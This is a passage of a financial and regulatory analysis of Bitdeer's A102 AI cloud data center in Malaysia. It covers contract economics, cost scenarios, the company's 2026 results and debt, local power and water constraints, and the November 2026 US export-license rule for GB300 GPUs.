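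The lender can seize the GPUs if payments stop, but GPUs lose value quickly, so the lender relies mainly on the customer's credit and on how much the customer must pay regardless of use. It can insist on seeing the customer's name and the contract terms that Bitdeer has not disclosed publicly. It may also hold back part of the loan until the equipment passes its tests, and Bitdeer would then have to cover that amount itself.

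Bitdeer's announcement describes its spending policy in two different ways. In the main text, the company says it develops data center capacity "consistent with contracted demand". In the legal notice at the end, it says it develops capacity "ahead of demand" and buys GPUs against contracted demand. Under the second policy, Bitdeer could end up paying for an empty data center but should not end up with GPUs that no customer has contracted for. This limits its risk, because the GPUs are the larger expense.

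### How a prepayment becomes revenue

Any prepayment counts toward the contract's $400 million. If the customer paid $75 million before service began, Bitdeer's cash would rise by that amount, but so would its liabilities, as deferred revenue, and it would not yet record any revenue or profit.

Once service begins, Bitdeer earns $20 million of revenue a quarter. If the contract credits the prepayment evenly over 20 quarters, $3.75 million of each quarter's revenue comes out of deferred revenue, and the customer pays the other $16.25 million in cash. After five years, the deferred revenue is zero, and Bitdeer has received $325 million in quarterly payments on top of the $75 million prepayment.

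The contract could instead credit the prepayment against the first bills. The revenue would be the same, but the customer would pay almost nothing for the first 11 months. During that time, Bitdeer would have to cover rent, electricity and loan repayments with money from elsewhere.

In effect, the customer is lending Bitdeer money and being repaid in computing. The loan may carry no stated interest, but a customer who pays early usually expects a lower price. Larger companies also raise money this way. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes customers as a key lender to CoreWeave, which received more from their advances than from its operations in the third quarter of 2026.

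Bitdeer's deferred revenue fell from about $128 million to $115 million in the first half of 2026, before it announced the A102 contracts. A large prepayment for the site should sharply increase deferred revenue on a later balance sheet, unless Bitdeer has delivered enough other prepaid services to offset it.

### What the racks cost

Nvidia does not publish a price for the GB300 NVL72, and buyers rarely disclose what they pay. In 2024 the bank HSBC estimated that the previous version, the GB200 NVL72, would sell for about $3 million a rack. The GB300 has newer GPUs with more memory, and memory chips became much more expensive from late 2025, so $3 million is probably too low for a GB300 rack bought in 2026.

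IREN's equipment order for its GB300 contract with Microsoft is a better guide. In November 2025 IREN agreed to pay Dell about $5.8 billion for GPUs and related equipment to fill 200 megawatts of IT capacity, or $29 million per megawatt. At that rate, equipment for half of A102 would cost about $138 million, or $4.9 million for each of the estimated 28 racks, including a share of the networking and other equipment.

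Bitdeer could pay more or less than IREN. It is a much smaller buyer and has no long-term supply agreement, which weakens its bargaining position, but suppliers sometimes discount a product when its successor arrives. The budget below has a low case of $3.5 million for the rack alone, plus 15% for networking, storage and installation, and a high case of $5 million plus 25%. These come to about $4.0 million and $6.3 million per rack, below and above IREN's price.

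### A five-year budget

Only the $400 million and the five-year term come from Bitdeer. Everything else in the table is an estimate or an assumption, including the 28 racks and the 4.75 megawatts of computer power. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Over five years | Low-cost case | High-cost case |
|---|---|---|
| 28 racks | $98 million, at $3.5 million each | $140 million, at $5 million each |
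| Networking, storage and installation | $15 million | $35 million |
| Rent | $29 million, at $100 per kilowatt per month | $57 million, at $200 |
| Electricity | $23 million, at $110 per megawatt-hour | $38 million, at $140 |
| Staff, software, repairs and insurance | $20 million | $40 million |
| Interest | $9 million | $26 million |
| **Total cost** | **$193 million** | **$336 million** |
| **Profit before tax and head-office costs** | **$207 million** | **$64 million** |

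The first two rows are also the depreciation. Accountants spread the price of a rack over its years of use rather than charging it all against profit on the day of purchase. Depreciation is $23 million a year in the low-cost case and $35 million in the high-cost case, assuming the racks are worth nothing at the end of that period.

The higher rent is about what Bitdeer's own tenant will pay at Tydal, Norway, and the lower rent is half of that. In the low-cost case, the computers draw 80% of their maximum power on average, and cooling and other overhead add 25%. In the high-cost case, they draw the maximum all the time, and overhead adds 30%. The figures for staff and other running costs, $4 million and $8 million a year, are the least certain because little is known about the support Bitdeer has promised.

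The low-cost case assumes that the customer prepays 60% of the equipment and Bitdeer borrows the rest at 8% interest. In the high-cost case, the customer prepays half and Bitdeer borrows the rest at 12%. In both cases, Bitdeer repays the principal evenly over the five years. For comparison, Bitdeer's total interest expense in the second quarter equaled about 7% a year on its borrowings. That average includes convertible notes, which carry low rates because their holders can exchange them for shares.

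Each GPU-hour costs Bitdeer $2.19 in the low-cost case and $3.81 in the high-cost case, and the customer pays an estimated $4.53. The margin depends on that unusually high price. At the $2.38 Bitdeer was getting for its existing GPUs in May, the contract would lose $1.43 per GPU-hour in the high-cost case.

If the customer's share holds 33 racks instead of 28, the extra equipment and interest reduce the profit in the high-cost case to about $28 million. With 28 racks, the equipment would have to cost about $230 million, or $8.2 million per rack, for the high-cost case to only break even.

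Bitdeer's existing AI cloud offers a rough check on the running costs. Excluding depreciation and share-based pay, it cost $12.3 million to run in the second quarter, or about $1.70 per hour for each of the 3,305 GPUs that outside customers were renting at the end of May. At that rate, A102 would cost roughly $150 million to run over five years, compared with $135 million for rent, electricity and other running costs in the high-cost case. The high-cost case is closer to Bitdeer's record so far, though a single large customer should be cheaper to serve than many small ones.

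### Delay, default and old GPUs

The next table applies three changes to the budget, one at a time. A delay appears twice because its cost depends on whether the contract's end date moves with the start date. The figures exclude penalties for late delivery, which Bitdeer has not disclosed.

| Change | Profit, low-cost case | Profit, high-cost case |
|---|---|---|
| None | $207 million | $64 million |
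| Service starts six months late, and the customer still takes five full years | $200 million | $49 million |
| Service starts six months late, and the end date stays the same | $167 million | $22 million |
| The customer stops paying halfway through year three | $89 million | Loss of $52 million |
| Bitdeer sells the equipment for 20% of its cost after year five | $229 million | $99 million |

**A six-month delay** would cost Bitdeer only the extra rent, wages and interest, at most about $15 million, if the customer still takes five full years of service. If the end date is fixed, Bitdeer would also lose $40 million of revenue, which is most of the profit in the high-cost case. A delay would also strain Bitdeer's cash, because a lender may expect its first payments on the original date.

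Delays could also come from the engineering work needed to make each rack run as a single machine. In April 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tried two servers from Bitdeer's GB200 racks in Malaysia. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* reports that the testers ran some training jobs but could not set up the software needed to confirm that the fast links between GPUs were working. They had little time, so this is weak evidence about Bitdeer's competence, but it shows the kind of problem that can delay a customer's acceptance tests after the power is on.

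**A default in year three.** In the table's default scenario, the customer pays for 30 months and then stops. The GPUs stand idle for six months, and a new customer rents them at half the original price for the last two years. Bitdeer collects $280 million instead of $400 million. Half price is a reasonable assumption because an AI company is most likely to fail when demand for computing is weak and rents are low.

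The prepayment may reduce Bitdeer's loss. If the contract credits it evenly over the term, half is still unearned when the customer defaults, about $34 million in the low-cost case and $44 million in the high-cost case. If Bitdeer could keep that money, it would lose only about $9 million in the high-cost case, but the contract or a bankruptcy court might require it to return some. If the prepayment had already gone toward the customer's first bills, Bitdeer would have none left to keep. The lender would still be owed about half of its original loan.

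The budget gives the equipment no value after year five, so Bitdeer does not need a good resale price to make a profit. Selling it for 20% of its cost would add between $23 million and $35 million. Renting the GPUs out for another year or two might bring in more, if they still worked and the rent exceeded the cost of power and space.

An AI cloud company can still get into trouble by expecting its GPUs to last too long. If Bitdeer spread the GPUs' cost over six years, it would report higher profits during the contract but have a sixth of the cost, $19 million to $29 million, left on its books at the end. It would have to write that off if nobody wanted the machines.

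### Bitdeer's results in 2026

Bitdeer's AI cloud has grown quickly but was not yet profitable in the second quarter of 2026. It had $14.0 million of revenue and $16.3 million of direct costs, a gross loss of $2.3 million, or 16 cents for every dollar of revenue. A year earlier, the gross loss was about 54 cents per dollar.

Depreciation and share-based pay made up only $4.0 million of the direct costs. Bitdeer listed an "AI cloud service fee" among the costs that had grown, which suggests it pays other companies for some of the capacity or services it sells. If so, its margins are a poor guide to those at A102, where it plans to own the GPUs and depreciation will be one of the largest costs.

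AI cloud revenue rose to $20.4 million in the third quarter, but EconoTimes did not report whether the business made a gross profit. To do so, it would have had to keep its costs from rising more than 25% from the previous quarter. EconoTimes reported that 95% of its GPUs were in use at the end of September, so using idle machines can't improve margins much. Better margins will have to come from higher prices, lower costs or new sites such as A102.

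The results for the whole company mostly reflect bitcoin mining. The table uses Bitdeer's (2026) first-quarter results, published in May, and its second-quarter results. The third-quarter figures come from the company's filing of 10 November, as reported in *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89% but gross margin falls and net loss widens* (Griffin, 2026). All the figures are unaudited.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
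|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $188.9 million | $228.8 million | $320.7 million |
| Gross profit or loss | Loss of $39.0 million | Loss of $8.5 million | Profit of $10.8 million |
| Gross margin | −20.7% | −3.7% | 3.4% |
| Net loss | $159.5 million | $92.3 million | $125.5 million |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $14.4 million | $31.1 million | $69.6 million |
| Cash at the end of the quarter, including restricted cash | $297.7 million | $496.3 million | $213.7 million |

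In the third quarter, Bitdeer's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, was 3.4%, down from 23.4% a year earlier. That left 3.4 cents of each dollar to pay for research, management and interest. The company blamed higher electricity and depreciation costs from its larger mining fleet, along with the staff and hosting costs of mining in other companies' data centers. A lower bitcoin price also held back revenue.

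Adjusted EBITDA looks much better because it leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and several other items. Depreciation is a real cost for a company that must keep replacing its computers. In the A102 budget, revenue minus running costs is 82% of revenue in the low-cost case and 66% in the high-cost case. Subtracting equipment and interest as well leaves a profit of 52% and 16%. A102 could therefore add a lot to Bitdeer's adjusted EBITDA but much less to its profit.

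#### Debt

Bitdeer had about $1.8 billion of borrowings at the end of June, up by nearly $350 million in six months. Its interest expense was $32.5 million in the second quarter, more than twice its AI cloud revenue.

Much of the debt is in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a set price. Bitdeer sold $400 million of them in late 2025, at 4% interest and due in 2031, according to Goodwin's *Bitdeer Completes $400 Million Convertible Senior Notes Offering* (2025). Holders can convert at about $17.77 a share, but they have no reason to while the shares trade well below that, as they did in August at $9.63. Bitdeer would have to repay the notes in cash if the price stayed that low. If the price rises enough, holders can take shares instead, which reduces other shareholders' stakes. Bitdeer also bought options that offset some of this dilution, up to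 a share price of about $27.88.

A more urgent debt is the $633 million that Bitdeer owed to a related party, a lender with close ties to the company. Bitdeer classed $491 million of this as due within a year of the end of June. It has pledged bitcoin as security for some of the loans. It regularly repays part of the debt and borrows again, so it may never have to repay the whole amount at once. But this depends on the lender agreeing to keep lending, and Bitdeer's cash at the end of September was less than half the amount due.

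#### Share sales and cash

Bitdeer raised $463.8 million by selling new shares in the second quarter, about twice its revenue for the period. Without those sales, it would have ended June with about $40 million of cash instead of $496.3 million, assuming it had spent and borrowed the same amounts.

Bitdeer's share count rose about 15% in the first half of the year, from 235.6 million to 271.8 million. An investor who owned 10% of the company in January and bought no more shares would have owned about 8.7% by the end of June. That smaller stake includes a claim on the money the new shares brought in, so whether the investor ends up better off depends on how well Bitdeer uses it.

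Share sales probably slowed after that. Bitdeer lost $0.46 a share in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026). Dividing the net loss by $0.46 gives an average of about 273 million shares for the quarter, almost the same number as at the end of June. A large sale in the last days of September would barely have changed the average, but the fall in cash makes one unlikely.

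Bitdeer's cash fell by about $283 million during the third quarter, but it can still afford A102 if the prepayments arrive. Equipping both halves of the site would require about $90 million to $175 million beyond the prepayments in the two budget cases, which is less than the cash Bitdeer held at the end of September. Raising the larger amount entirely by selling new shares at the August price of $9.63 would take about 18 million shares, increasing the share count by nearly 7%.

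### Management's case and the critics'

Management argues that it is taking limited risks. Bitdeer found customers for all of A102 on five-year terms before the power was on, and it expects customer prepayments to cover most of the equipment cost in such deals. If it collects the prepayments, it could finance A102 with far less borrowing than a company that buys GPUs first and looks for customers afterward.

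The budget supports that argument for this contract. The contract makes money even with high costs and a six-month delay, as long as the customer keeps paying.

Chief financial officer Michael Potter also argued in Bitdeer's second-quarter results that the company benefits from owning everything from the power supply to the hardware. That applies to its bitcoin mines, where it uses machines of its own design. At A102, Bitdeer buys its GPUs from Nvidia's suppliers and probably rents the building, so other companies will take a share of the revenue.

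Critics are more concerned with the rest of the company. Griffin cites the investment research site OptimistFi, which argues that Bitdeer has to turn its capacity into lasting gross profit before its capital spending overwhelms shareholders. Griffin concludes from the 3.4% margin that Bitdeer has not yet done so. Comparison with the previous year supports that view, although the margin improved in each quarter of 2026.

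A102 is too small to change Bitdeer's overall finances by itself. If both halves perform as budgeted, together they will earn about $26 million to $83 million a year, while Bitdeer lost $377 million in the first nine months of 2026.

Bitdeer will also have to spend much more before most of its AI income arrives. At the prices in the budget, the 128 racks it plans for Johor Bahru would cost between $515 million and $800 million. TheEnergyMag reported that the Tydal data center needs about $500 million more, which Bitdeer intends to finance partly with debt. Prepayments may cover much of the cost in Johor Bahru, but each new site still needs some money from Bitdeer, and a delay at one site could leave less money for the next.

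CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, has grown without ever making a profit and hopes to make its first in 2028, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave targets 2028 profitability as AI demand surges* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it had $3.66 billion of revenue, several times Bitdeer's annual revenue, and an interest bill of $846 million, or 23% of its revenue. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, says its signed contracts are more than enough to cover its debts.

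Both can be true, because a fast-growing provider pays interest on equipment that is not yet bringing in revenue. Interest is only 2% to 7% of revenue in the A102 budget, which covers a single site with large prepayments and a loan that shrinks every year. Bitdeer's total interest bill will shrink only if it repays loans on old sites faster than it borrows for new ones.

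## Why is the computing in Malaysia, and which rules apply to it?

Bitdeer can get power in Malaysia sooner than in some other countries, and until recently it could get Nvidia's GPUs there fairly easily. When it announced the first A102 contract in August 2026, the United States was not enforcing a license requirement for sending such chips to a Singapore-based company in Malaysia. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a US license to ship GB300 racks to Bitdeer in Malaysia, and Bitdeer has not said whether the racks for A102 arrived before then. Malaysia's own limits on power and water are less of a threat to the site, because they mainly affect projects that still need approval.

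### Available power

When A102 sold out, Bitdeer said it was building in places with "strong power availability" that are close to fast-growing business demand for AI.

National figures support the claim about power. Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof told parliament in October that data center projects had approval for 12.3 gigawatts of electricity supply as of August, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). Demand from all users in Peninsular Malaysia peaked at about 20 gigawatts in 2024. A102 needs less than a thousandth of the approved supply.

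Much of the approved supply is not yet in use. Fadillah expects data centers to need at most 8.39 gigawatts by 2030, about two-thirds of the approved amount. Some developers build in stages, and others may never finish. National totals also cannot show whether the grid in Cyberjaya, where A102 most likely is, has 9.5 megawatts to spare.

Quick access to power is probably a bigger attraction than the total supply. In 2023 Tenaga Nasional, the peninsula's electricity utility, introduced a fast track that aims to connect large data centers in about a year instead of three or four. At Bitdeer's site in Niles, Ohio, the wait is more than three years. A102 may not have needed a new high-voltage connection, since it is small and Bitdeer is probably leasing the building.

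Malaysian electricity is expensive by Bitdeer's standards. The average base tariff on the peninsula has been 45.4 sen per kilowatt-hour since July 2025, or about $114 per megawatt-hour at four ringgit to the dollar. Bitdeer paid an average of about $45 per megawatt-hour across its sites in 2025. A data center in Malaysia may pay more or less than the average tariff, depending on its peak demand and the voltage of its connection.

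An AI cloud can afford the higher electricity price because it earns much more from each unit of electricity. The first A102 contract should bring in about $1,900 for every megawatt-hour that the customer's share of the site can supply, compared with revenue of about $90 per megawatt-hour for Bitdeer as a whole in the second quarter of 2026. If A102's electricity price rose 10%, serving the first contract would cost only $2 million to $4 million more over five years.

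The current tariff period ends in December 2027, less than a year after service is due to begin. Bitdeer has not said whether it or its customers would pay for any later increase.

### Nearby demand and Singapore's limits

Singapore's restrictions explain much of Malaysia's data center growth. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, and since resuming in 2022 it has allowed only limited additions. Its 2024 plan offered at least 300 more megawatts, about a fortieth of what Malaysia has approved. Johor, just across the strait, attracted $35 billion of investment after Singapore's pause, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026).

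Data center and cloud investment in Malaysia has continued to grow. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $31 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. This is evidence that companies want to build in Malaysia, but their customers may be elsewhere. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warned that some Malaysian projects depend on demand from China.

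Cloud customers also have little technical reason to be near their GPUs. A signal takes about 3 milliseconds to make the round trip through optical fiber between Singapore and Cyberjaya, which are roughly 300 kilometers apart. The round trip from California takes at least about 140 milliseconds. That delay could matter for a voice assistant, but not for a training run that lasts weeks.

Some customers need to keep their data in a particular country or want a provider in their own time zone. Bitdeer has not said where the A102 customer is or what it will use the GPUs for, so we can't tell whether proximity mattered in this contract. Available power is a better-supported reason for choosing Malaysia.

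### Local approval, power and water

A data center developer in Malaysia needs planning permission from the local council, an electricity supply agreement with the utility, and enough water. State governments control land and water and can restrict new sites. In July 2026 the federal trade ministry said the government would approve projects only if there was enough energy and water for residents and local industries, according to The Star's *Government to approve data centre projects only if energy, water supply are* (2026).

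Authorities still will not allow a new data center unless its developer can secure enough water without affecting household supply, Saidina (2026) reported on 23 November in *Pembangunan pusat data harus berupaya pastikan bekalan air cukup*. In late 2025, Johor had already stopped approving the types of data center that use the most water. Residents there held Malaysia's first community protests against a data center in 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

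These restrictions are much narrower than a national ban, and they are unlikely to stop A102, because a building due to receive power within months should already have its main approvals. Bitdeer has not said whether it or a landlord holds them. Cyberjaya is in the state of Selangor, so Johor's rules do not apply there. If A102 is in Johor, as w.media reported, the state's restrictions would probably affect a later expansion more than the current building.

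Water could still matter once the site is running. GB300 racks reuse the liquid that cools their chips, but the building has to release the heat outdoors, and some buildings do this by evaporating water. At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, a common industry average, 9.5 megawatts of computers would use about 410,000 liters a day at full load, as much as roughly 1,800 people in Malaysia use at home. Dry coolers use almost no water but need more electricity. Bitdeer has not said which kind of cooling A102 has.

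Short commitments from some data center operators could make it harder for Malaysia to recover the cost of new power plants and transmission lines, according to Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system*. A102's customers have signed for five years, while a power plant may take 20 years or more to pay for itself. Malaysia could respond by requiring longer commitments or charging data centers more. Bitdeer would then bear the extra cost unless its contracts let it pass that on.

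### When a GB300 needs a US license

US export rules apply to a GB300 rack even if it never enters the United States, because Nvidia's manufacturers in Taiwan use American technology to make the chips. A shipment from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia can therefore require an export license from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

The bureau decides which chips to control partly by their total processing performance, or TPP. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using whichever number format gives the highest result. A GB300 GPU can perform about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 60,000, compared with the main control threshold of 4,800.

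#### Before November 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips in most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration still required licenses for chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were shipped. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this in guidance on 31 May.

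*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the policy of non-enforcement remained in place for other buyers. This was the policy when Bitdeer announced both A102 contracts. Bitdeer is headquartered in Singapore, so a supplier could generally send it GPUs in Malaysia without a license.

#### The current rule

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers chips more likely to be diverted to forbidden users from these countries than from most others.

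A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive the chips without this license if the required reports are filed. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Bitdeer does not qualify because it is based in Singapore. Renting the GPUs to an American customer would probably not change this, because Bitdeer would still receive and run the racks.

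The table shows how the rule applies to different situations at a Malaysian data center, assuming there are no other restrictions, such as a ban on dealing with a particular company.

| Situation since 19 November 2026 | Is a US license needed? |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships new GB300 racks to Bitdeer | Yes |
| A distributor already in Malaysia transfers its racks to Bitdeer | Yes |
| A supplier ships racks to a US-headquartered company for its own use | No, if the reports are filed |
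| Bitdeer keeps using racks it received earlier to serve a customer with no headquarters or parent in an embargoed country or Macau | No |
| Bitdeer starts renting 500 GB300 GPUs to a company with headquarters in China | Yes, unless they run an exempt recommendation system |
| Bitdeer rents 100 of the GB300 GPUs it already has to the same company, which has no others at a linked site | No |

The second row means that a supplier could not have avoided the rule by storing racks in a Malaysian warehouse and selling them later. Under certain conditions, racks already on their way on 19 November may qualify for a 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

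#### Who applies, and what the buyer promises

The company sending the racks normally applies for the license. If the racks ship from the United States, the American exporter or its agent applies. If they ship from another country, the server maker or distributor there can apply. Bitdeer might have to apply itself if it moved racks to Malaysia from a site in another country.

The application identifies the chips, the buyer, where the chips will operate and their intended use. The buyer normally signs a statement saying how it will use the chips and promising not to resell or re-export them without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules for license applications, *Part 748*, make the buyer's certifications legally binding. The November rule also amended Part 748, so suppliers may now have to ask for more than before.

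Exporters and data centers must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A supplier therefore has to check Bitdeer, and Bitdeer has to check the companies that rent its GPUs.

### Does renting out a GPU count as exporting it?

For years, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules. It gave that advice in 2009 and repeated it in 2014. A data center could therefore rent GPUs to a foreign company even if sending that company the same chips would have required a license, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

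Under the November rule, renting computing to a foreign company does not in itself require a license. But a license is required when the supplier or data center knows that advanced chips will provide a large amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world and covers indirect as well as direct access, so using a middleman does not remove the requirement.

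Under US export law, a company has "knowledge" of something if it is aware that it is highly probable, and it cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. Bitdeer therefore needs to know who its customers are and whether they resell the computing to others.

The limit is 12 million TPP in total across all the chips that serve covered companies. A GB300 GPU has about 60,000 TPP, so the limit equals about 200 of them. Two full racks, with 144 GPUs, stay below it, but a third would bring the total to 216 and exceed it. The first A102 customer's share probably has room for about 2,016 GPUs, roughly ten times the limit.

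Splitting a large cluster between buildings would not necessarily avoid the rule, because data centers count together if their operator has networked them to share resources and work as one system. This could affect Bitdeer, which has other sites in Malaysia.

The rule also covers a change of customer after the chips arrive. Suppose an A102 customer defaulted in 2029, and the only company willing to rent all the GPUs it had been using had a parent in China. Bitdeer would need a US license to rent to that company at that scale. The rule leaves Bitdeer with fewer possible replacement customers, which could increase its loss from a default.

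Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, are exempt. The bureau says they do not pose the same national security threat. It will consider license applications for other remote access case by case, so approval is possible but not guaranteed.

Data centers that were already providing computing above the limit to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license. This period does not apply to A102, which had not begun service when the rule took effect.

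The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legality of past data center projects that served such companies "contestable", and the opinions from 2009 and 2014 support that criticism. The dispute should matter little for A102, whose service had not started, but it could affect operators that relied on the old position.

### Could the rule delay A102?

If Bitdeer already had the racks in Malaysia on 19 November, it needs no new license to install them and rent them to a customer outside the restricted group. If the racks were still in a factory abroad, their supplier needs a license before shipping them.

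The site is due to enter service by the end of March, and the licensing timetable could make that difficult. US regulations give the government 90 days to decide on a license application or refer it to the president, but time spent waiting for more information may not count. Even without such delays, an application filed on the day the rule took effect could take until 17 February. That would leave six weeks to ship the racks, install them and get them through the customer's tests, about half the time Bitdeer has allowed for installation and startup at Johor Bahru.

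A six-month licensing delay would reduce Bitdeer's estimated profit on the first contract by $7 million to $42 million. A refusal would be much worse. Bitdeer might be able to send the racks to Norway, which is not one of the five countries that now need a license, but it would have to find space there and the customer would have to agree. Without that agreement, Bitdeer could owe money for an empty building in Malaysia and have to return any prepayment.

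The contract probably assigns the risk of a license delay to one side. Many long-term contracts excuse a supplier when government action prevents delivery, but it is not known whether this one does.

Companies may need some time to learn how the Bureau of Industry and Security will apply the rule. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but the bureau still has to process the applications. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported on the day the rule took effect that Malaysian companies need clearer guidance and help with licensing.

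The rule may also change. The bureau is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, and companies are likely to comment on the 12 million limit and the treatment of linked sites. Members of Congress also want to add more export controls to the annual defense bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). A102's contracts run until about 2032, so the rules could be loosened or tightened before they end.

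### The effect on Malaysia's market

The rule could affect A102 even if A102's own customers are unaffected. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that he expects the restrictions to reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new data centers in Southeast Asia (reported in 박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*).

If operators lose Chinese customers, they will have to compete harder for other customers. That could lower the rent Bitdeer can charge for its GPUs when a contract ends or a customer defaults. But licensing could also keep new GPUs out of Malaysia, making the ones already there more valuable. It is too early to know which effect will be stronger.

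The change may affect Bitdeer sooner through its borrowing. Mustaffa reports that investors and lenders have been reassessing the risks of Malaysian data centers since the rule came out. A lender considering financing A102 would want to know whether its GPUs had arrived and whether its customers could lawfully use them. If both were true, Bitdeer's contracts would be safer than those of an operator still waiting for a license.

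### Malaysia's own controls on chips

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia or send them through the country. Anyone doing so must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The ministry based the requirement on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets it control sensitive goods even when they are not on its published list.

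Bitdeer would need this permit to move the GB300 racks from Malaysia to another country, for example after the A102 contracts end, but not to bring them into Malaysia or use them there. Selling the GPUs abroad could therefore require both a Malaysian permit and a US license. That could lower their resale price, because sales would take longer and some buyers would not be eligible. Bitdeer could still sell them within Malaysia, although the current US rule would require a license for that too unless the buyer was exempt.

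Malaysia may soon supervise how data centers use chips as well as where they send those chips. On 12 November, the government said it was considering a law to oversee data center operations and the use of high-performance chips, according to 박, who cited Reuters. Such a law could require operators to disclose who their customers are or where their GPUs are. The government had not adopted the law when the US rule appeared a few days later.

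For now, Malaysia is telling data center operators to follow the American restrictions. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said so on 18 November, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate, because under the November rule the United States will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. Data centers have brought Malaysia nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, and most advanced AI sites there need American chips.

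### What Bitdeer has told investors

Bitdeer's August announcements came before the new rule and did not mention export licenses. The sell-out release listed "equipment delivery schedules" among the risks that could change the company's results and referred readers to its annual report for others. That wording is broad enough to include a license delay, but an investor would not have learned from it that one was likely.

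Even with a license, Bitdeer might have to wait behind larger customers or pay more, because it has no long-term GPU supply agreement. Bitdeer AI (2026) called itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner when it launched its GB200 system in Malaysia in January, and by August it described itself as a "preferred" partner. Nvidia gives this status to cloud companies that offer services on its equipment. It may help Bitdeer get technical support and buy GPUs, but it does not exempt the company from US export rules. The January launch is evidence that Bitdeer could get advanced Nvidia systems into Malaysia under the old policy, but the company has not announced a US license for any shipment under the new one.

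## How far along is Bitdeer toward its 350-megawatt target?

Bitdeer has secured about 95% of the space for its 350-megawatt AI cloud target but has announced contracts for only about 7% of the target. It aims to deliver all 350 megawatts by the first quarter of 2028. The AI cloud grew about tenfold in the year to September 2026, far less than Bitdeer had forecast. A102 accounts for 9.5 megawatts, or 2.7% of the target. On 31 August, when Bitdeer last gave a date for A102, it still expected service to start in the first quarter of 2027.

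### Space, contracts, GPUs and revenue

| Stage | Latest figure | Share of 350 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Space secured | About 332 IT megawatts | 95% |
| Capacity contracted | About 25 megawatts: all of A102 and over 70% of A201 in Johor Bahru | 7% |
| GPUs installed | 4,328, which need an estimated 6 to 10 megawatts | 2% to 3% |
| Revenue earned | $20.4 million in the third quarter of 2026 | Not applicable |

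The first figure comes from Bitdeer's third-quarter results, as EconoTimes reported. Much of that space is not ready to use. At the end of July, Bitdeer had only 2 megawatts of AI cloud capacity online.

The contracted figure is an estimate that adds 70% of A201's 21.7 megawatts to all 9.5 of A102's. It leaves out smaller deals because Bitdeer does not publish their size.

The power estimate for the installed GPUs assumes that each uses 1.3 to 2.4 kilowatts, depending on the model and the surrounding equipment. At 1.3 kilowatts each, the 2-megawatt site in Cyberjaya could power about 1,500 GPUs, so Bitdeer probably keeps most of them in other companies' data centers. That would also explain the service fees it pays.

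The target is for data center capacity, so Bitdeer could meet it with powered buildings that have no GPUs or customers. In the main text of its August release, Bitdeer described the target as "350MW of AI Cloud data center capacity", but in the company description below, it wrote "up to 350MW of AI-ready data center capacity". The second version is easier to meet, because a building can be ready for AI without being part of the AI cloud business.

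Filling the space with GPUs would be much harder than securing it. To have 350 megawatts of GPUs running by the end of March 2028, Bitdeer would need to add about 19 megawatts, or two sites the size of A102, every month from October 2026. At the price IREN agreed to pay Dell, equipment for the 325 megawatts without announced contracts would cost about $9.4 billion. Customers might prepay half, but the rest would be more than twice Bitdeer's total borrowings at the end of June.

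### The deals of August and September 2026

On 4 August Bitdeer leased out 121 megawatts of IT capacity at Tydal, Norway, where it had been mining bitcoin. The tenant, a subsidiary of Volta, is to pay about $4.7 billion over 16 years, an average of $294 million a year. The computers will serve an end customer that Bitdeer did not name but calls "a leading AI lab".

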